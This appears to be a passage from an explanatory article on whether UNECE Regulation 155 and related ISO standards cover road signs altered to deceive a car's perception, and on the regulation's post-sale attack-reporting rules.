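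When a paintball mark makes a car misread a stop sign, the misreading seems to fall within the standard. If someone designed the marks to fool the car, the misreading is arguably a cybersecurity threat and so outside the standard. The car makes the same mistake either way, and the engineer may never learn the cause. ISO plans to revise the standard.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to assess and manage cybersecurity risks before they can get a new type of vehicle approved in countries that apply the regulation. An annex lists threats they must consider. The list includes false messages sent to the car, interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, but not altered road signs. Its example of manipulated sensor information is a magnet used to tamper with a gearbox sensor.

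The countermeasures listed for manipulated sensors wouldn't help much either. They require manufacturers to prevent and detect unauthorised access, but anyone can walk up to a public road sign. Elsewhere the annex suggests comparing data from different sources, as a car does when it checks its camera against a map, but it lists this as a defence against attempts to get round monitoring systems or falsify driving data such as mileage.

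Manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk". After almost a decade of published experiments, a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that altered signs are irrelevant. A lawyer might still make that argument, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any component of the car.

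The regulation names ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, as an example of what assessors should know. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a vehicle security company, advises manufacturers to base their procedures on that standard and to analyse the annex's threats for each vehicle type. A manufacturer that considered only the threats in the annex could miss altered signs.

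The regulation's reporting rules may be more useful than its list of threats. Manufacturers must monitor vehicles for attacks after they go on sale, be able to supply data for investigating them, and report to the approval authority at least once a year, including on new kinds of attack. These reports could become the first systematic record of attempts to deceive cars on public roads, but only if manufacturers count an altered sign as a cyberattack and the authorities publish what they learn.
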